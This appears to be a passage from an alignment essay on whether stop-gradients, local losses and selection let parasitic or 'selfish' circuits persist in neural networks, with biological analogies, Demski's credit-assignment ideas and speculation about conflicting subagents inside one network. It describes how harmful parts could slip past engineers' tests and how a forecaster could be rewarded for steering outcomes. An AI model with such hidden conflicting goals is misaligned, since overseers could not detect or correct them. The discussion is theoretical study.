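Full backpropagation gives every weight a gradient, but that gradient can be very small, or zero, as it is for an inactive unit. Suppose a network's output is *gA* + (1 − *g*)*B*, where *A* and *B* are the outputs of two circuits and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each contributes. The gradient for the first circuit's weights is multiplied by *g*. If *g* is 0.001 for the current input, that input changes the circuit a thousandth as much as it would if *g* were 1. End-to-end training therefore already limits how much a circuit changes on inputs for which the network hardly uses it.

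The gradient also leaves out some of a network's effects. A traffic forecast, for example, can change which roads drivers choose, and so the traffic the network has to predict the next day. Ordinary training treats each day's data as fixed and gives the first forecast no credit for this effect. Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, compares this to a stop-gradient and thinks it is good. If the gradient flowed through the drivers' choices, training would reward the network for making traffic easier to predict as well as for predicting it better.

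A circuit could still gain from such an effect by accident, but Demski argues informally that it would usually lose out. Suppose a circuit's forecast raises today's loss by 0.1 and lowers tomorrow's by 0.5, and that circuits grow in proportion to their share of any reduction. If ten circuits can make tomorrow's easy prediction equally well, the first circuit gets credit for only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 it added to today's loss. Demski says such a circuit may not "make rent" and calls the other nine parasites. If no other circuit could make the prediction, the first circuit would get credit for the full 0.5 and grow.

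So even full backpropagation trains the parts of a network on only some of the effects of what they do, and blocking the rest can be a safeguard.

### What shielding removes

Methods that keep the final loss from updating a layer differ in what they use instead. The table shows how one update changes w₁ in the three-layer network, where w₁ starts at 2.

| Training of layer 1 | What changes w₁ | New value |
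|---|---|---|
| End to end | The gradient of the final loss | 1.985 |
| Synthetic gradient | An estimate of that gradient | 1.99 |
| Stop-gradient and auxiliary head | The gradient of a local loss | 2.005 |
| Frozen | Nothing | 2 |

Only frozen weights are protected from being overwritten. A local loss changes a layer as readily as the final loss does, but towards a different target. In the blockwise language models, the first block did most of the next-token prediction, so its local loss had clearly changed it a great deal. In a locally trained layer, a circuit that did nothing for the auxiliary head would be no less likely to be overwritten than a useless circuit in an end-to-end network.

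Weight decay also weakens useless circuits, and it doesn't depend on backpropagation. If each step removes 0.01% of every weight, a circuit that receives no gradient keeps about 37% of its strength after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. To last, such a circuit would have to be exempt from decay as well.

Elmore mentions that a part can also become "update-proof" if disturbing it would raise the loss. This can happen under full backpropagation, and it is usually harmless, because the part lasts by being useful. Such a part resembles a gene in which almost any mutation is fatal. The exception is a part that matters only because the rest of the network has adapted to it. A different arrangement might work better, but gradient descent can't get there if every small step on the way makes the loss worse.

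### Accumulating without improving

Parts that rarely change can accumulate even if nothing copies them. Suppose a working unit has a 0.1% chance of becoming inactive in every 1,000 steps and never recovers once it does. After a million steps, about 63% of the units are inactive. If 1% of the inactive units recovered in every 1,000 steps, the inactive share would level off at about 9%. Elmore's prediction is plausible in this limited sense, because anything that lowers the chance of recovery raises the inactive share.

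But in this example, units get stuck without becoming more likely to do so, since the chance of becoming inactive is 0.1% at both the beginning and the end. Elmore goes further and suggests that circuits may evolve "more and more elaborate ways of resisting updating". For that to happen, circuits would have to vary, and the variants that last longer would have to pass on the traits that made them last.

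A network normally has only one copy of each circuit. A circuit has to change to get better at anything, including persisting, so the better it already is at persisting, the fewer chances it has to improve. Genes avoid this problem because they leave mutated copies.

Elmore also points out that gradient descent has no direct equivalent of recombination. Recombination keeps changing which alleles occur together, so an allele can't form a lasting alliance against the rest of the genome. It spreads best by helping to build a good organism with whatever alleles accompany it. The closest thing in machine learning may be dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others.

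The lack of recombination seems less worrying than it sounds, because the weights of an ordinary network stay together, like the genes of an asexual organism, and so share one fate anyway. A module that engineers copied into one network after another would be more like a gene in a sexual species, and it would start to matter which other parts it was combined with.

### Growth as a substitute for copying

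One reply is that a part doesn't need copies if it can grow. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies weight patterns that reduce the error and shrinks others. (It also says that its authors know of no deliberate use of local variation and selection in the design of neural networks, although continual backpropagation, published the year before, is a fairly clear case.)

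In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model this kind of growth under one common loss. They assume that a network already contains two separate subnetworks. One detects a core feature, which always gives the right answer, and the other detects a shortcut, which is easier to learn but ultimately misleading. The players in their game are the training examples, and each chooses which subnetwork to push the updates towards. A strategy scores higher if the resulting update reduces that example's loss more. Examples move towards the better strategy, with occasional random switches. As those switches become rare, the population spends nearly all its time favouring the shortcut if every update uses all the data, and the core feature if updates use small random batches.

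They also trained a network to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, with each digit coloured red or green. The network learned colour first, and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, while using smaller batches made it rely less on colour.

Even with full backpropagation, the shortcut subnetwork can grow while the network gets worse at its real task. But it grows by reducing the common loss on the training data. The problem is in those data, which let the network use colour instead of shape.

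The argument about growth applies better to Hebbian rules than to stop-gradients. Oja's rule helps strong connections grow stronger, and pruning could then remove the weaker ones. A stop-gradient doesn't create this loop, because the weights in the layer below it grow or shrink as the local loss requires.

### Whether lasting parts do harm

Elmore's biological examples include selfish elements that harm their hosts, some that make little difference and some that became useful. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. One family, the P elements, entered wild fruit flies after researchers had collected the main laboratory strains. Wild flies evolved a way to silence them, but laboratory flies had no such defence, and crosses between the two produced sterile offspring. Elements that have long been in a species tend to insert themselves only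 where they do little damage. Vertebrates use machinery from transposable elements to assemble the genes for their antibodies.

So we can infer little about whether a part will do harm from the fact that it can persist without helping the whole. The clearest evidence of harm in networks is Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with frozen layers. Those layers lacked small corrections that the upper layers would have passed down, but they hadn't got worse.

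The rest of a network can often compensate for a harmful shielded part, much as a host genome silences a transposable element, unless that part has thrown away information that later layers need. Engineers who compare finished networks will also tend to reject one with a harmful part, but only if the harm shows up in their tests, so a part that does damage only in unusual situations could get through. This is a concern for alignment, though it also applies to networks trained end to end.

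A direct test of Elmore's prediction would compare similar networks trained with and without stop-gradients. Researchers could remove circuits one at a time, count those whose removal lowers the final loss, and check whether the same circuits had changed unusually little during training. The blockwise experiments described earlier can't settle whether the prediction is right, because a higher final loss could come from harmful circuits or from missing information.

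### Local credit without parasites

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski describes Holland's bucket brigade, an early method of giving credit to the separate parts of a learning system. It attracted free-riding rules, which Demski calls parasites, and the field then split. "Michigan-style" systems kept Holland's local credit, while "Pittsburgh-style" systems evolved whole sets of rules that were kept or discarded together. Demski compares the first to a company that promotes and fires individual employees, and the second to customers who choose between whole companies.

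The Pittsburgh approach gives the rules a shared fate, but it wastes information. If a set of 50 rules fails, the result doesn't show which rules were at fault. Demski argues that backpropagation made the choice unnecessary for problems with a well-defined loss, because it uses the whole network's result to assign correct credit to each part, whereas the bucket brigade assigned credit badly.

This suggests a different explanation from Elmore's. The parasites in classifier systems spread because credit was inaccurate and also determined which rules survived. A stop-gradient can make credit less accurate, but it doesn't connect credit to survival.

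Demski also describes a case in which shielding protects a system. Learning to predict is relatively simple because the correct answer shows how to adjust the prediction. Learning to act is harder because the learner never sees what its other options would have earned. A common solution is to learn to predict reward first and then use the predictions to train the actions, as actor-critic methods do. Demski tentatively thinks the predicting part has to be kept free of practical aims, or it will be corrupted as the bucket brigade was.

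In the earlier example of an actor and critic, the critic's estimate for an action of size *a* was *ca*, and the correct value of *c* was 1. If the gradient of the actor's objective also reached the critic, *c* would change at a rate of *a* − *a*²(*c* − 1). With *a* held at 1, *c* would settle at 2, and the critic's estimate would be twice the true reward. Blocking the gradient lets *c* settle at 1. Here the unblocked gradient would cause the error because the actor's objective is only a stand-in for the reward.

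### Several agents inside one network

Elmore's argument treats full backpropagation as the safe case. *Selection processes for subagents* asks whether end-to-end training could itself produce a network made of several agents. By subagents it means modules that each act on coherent preferences of their own. It lists five ways in which training might favour them:

- **Speed.** An animal that may have to fight or flee, depending on how strong a predator turns out to be, does better if it prepares both responses at once. A network with few layers might likewise run several planners side by side.
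- **Simplicity.** Several small circuits, each for one goal, may be easier for gradient descent to find than one large circuit that handles all the goals.
- **Prediction of others.** A network that has to predict groups of people or animals might learn a model of each one, and then use those models to choose its own actions.
- **Changing goals.** If the need to find food is constant and the need to hide comes and goes, separate modules may be cheaper to learn than a single one that is repeatedly altered.
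- **Useful opposition.** If a critic or an adversary improves performance, training might build one inside the network.

The essay's picture of such a network comes from *Why Subagents?*, which is about agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that they don't rank every pair of situations. A committee that acts only when no member loses can have such preferences. Suppose two members each start with a score of 1, and the committee can move to a situation worth 3 to the first and 1 to the second, or to one with those scores reversed. It would accept either move and then refuse to swap, so its final position depends on which offer came first.

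*Selection processes for subagents* describes itself as a very rough outline and leaves open whether even human brains contain subagents. For the first process, it proposes giving a network a crucial fact only at its last layer and checking whether the network has prepared several plans in advance. Such plans would show that the network divides its work, but not that its modules have conflicting interests.

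A single loss would shape the weights of all the subagents trained on it, and each subagent would last as long as the network did. They could still conflict when the network is in use. A module that had learned to seek food and one that had learned to hide might each keep pursuing its own goal in a situation that training never covered, and perhaps neither would do what the engineers wanted. In *Partial Agency*, Demski considers the similar idea that a limited agent is a collection of full agents that hold one another back, and finds it a little true but not the most useful way to think.

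If such modules exist, conflicting goals can arise inside a network even with full backpropagation. Stop-gradients might make such conflicts more likely, because modules with different losses have different targets from the start.

### Breeding and wild selection

Some writers on alignment think training should be compared to selective breeding, not natural selection. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and the conditions they live in, as engineers choose the data and the loss. Dogs, for example, became friendlier to people because people favoured friendly dogs. Demski makes the related point that artificial evolution can't rely on natural reproductive success, so someone has to decide what to keep.

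The comparison weakens one reason to expect selfish AI. *The Selfish Machine* notes that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that cooperation evolves only under specific conditions, so alien life that evolved this way might well show the effects. A network trained for a purpose need not have that history. Gradient descent also gives engineers finer control than breeders have, because it calculates a change for every weight instead of waiting for a useful mutation. This control is only as good as the loss, however, because training that rewards the wrong trait will produce it, just as breeding for that trait would.

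Selective breeding can leave selfish parts in place. People have bred maize for thousands of years, and it still carries a meiotic driver. Breeders choose whole plants, but the driver gains its advantage inside the plant, when the egg cells form. Engineers who choose between whole networks would miss selfish parts in the same way if something inside the networks copied some parts more than others. A stop-gradient doesn't copy parts, but engineers would be copying them selectively if they reused the blocks with the best local scores.
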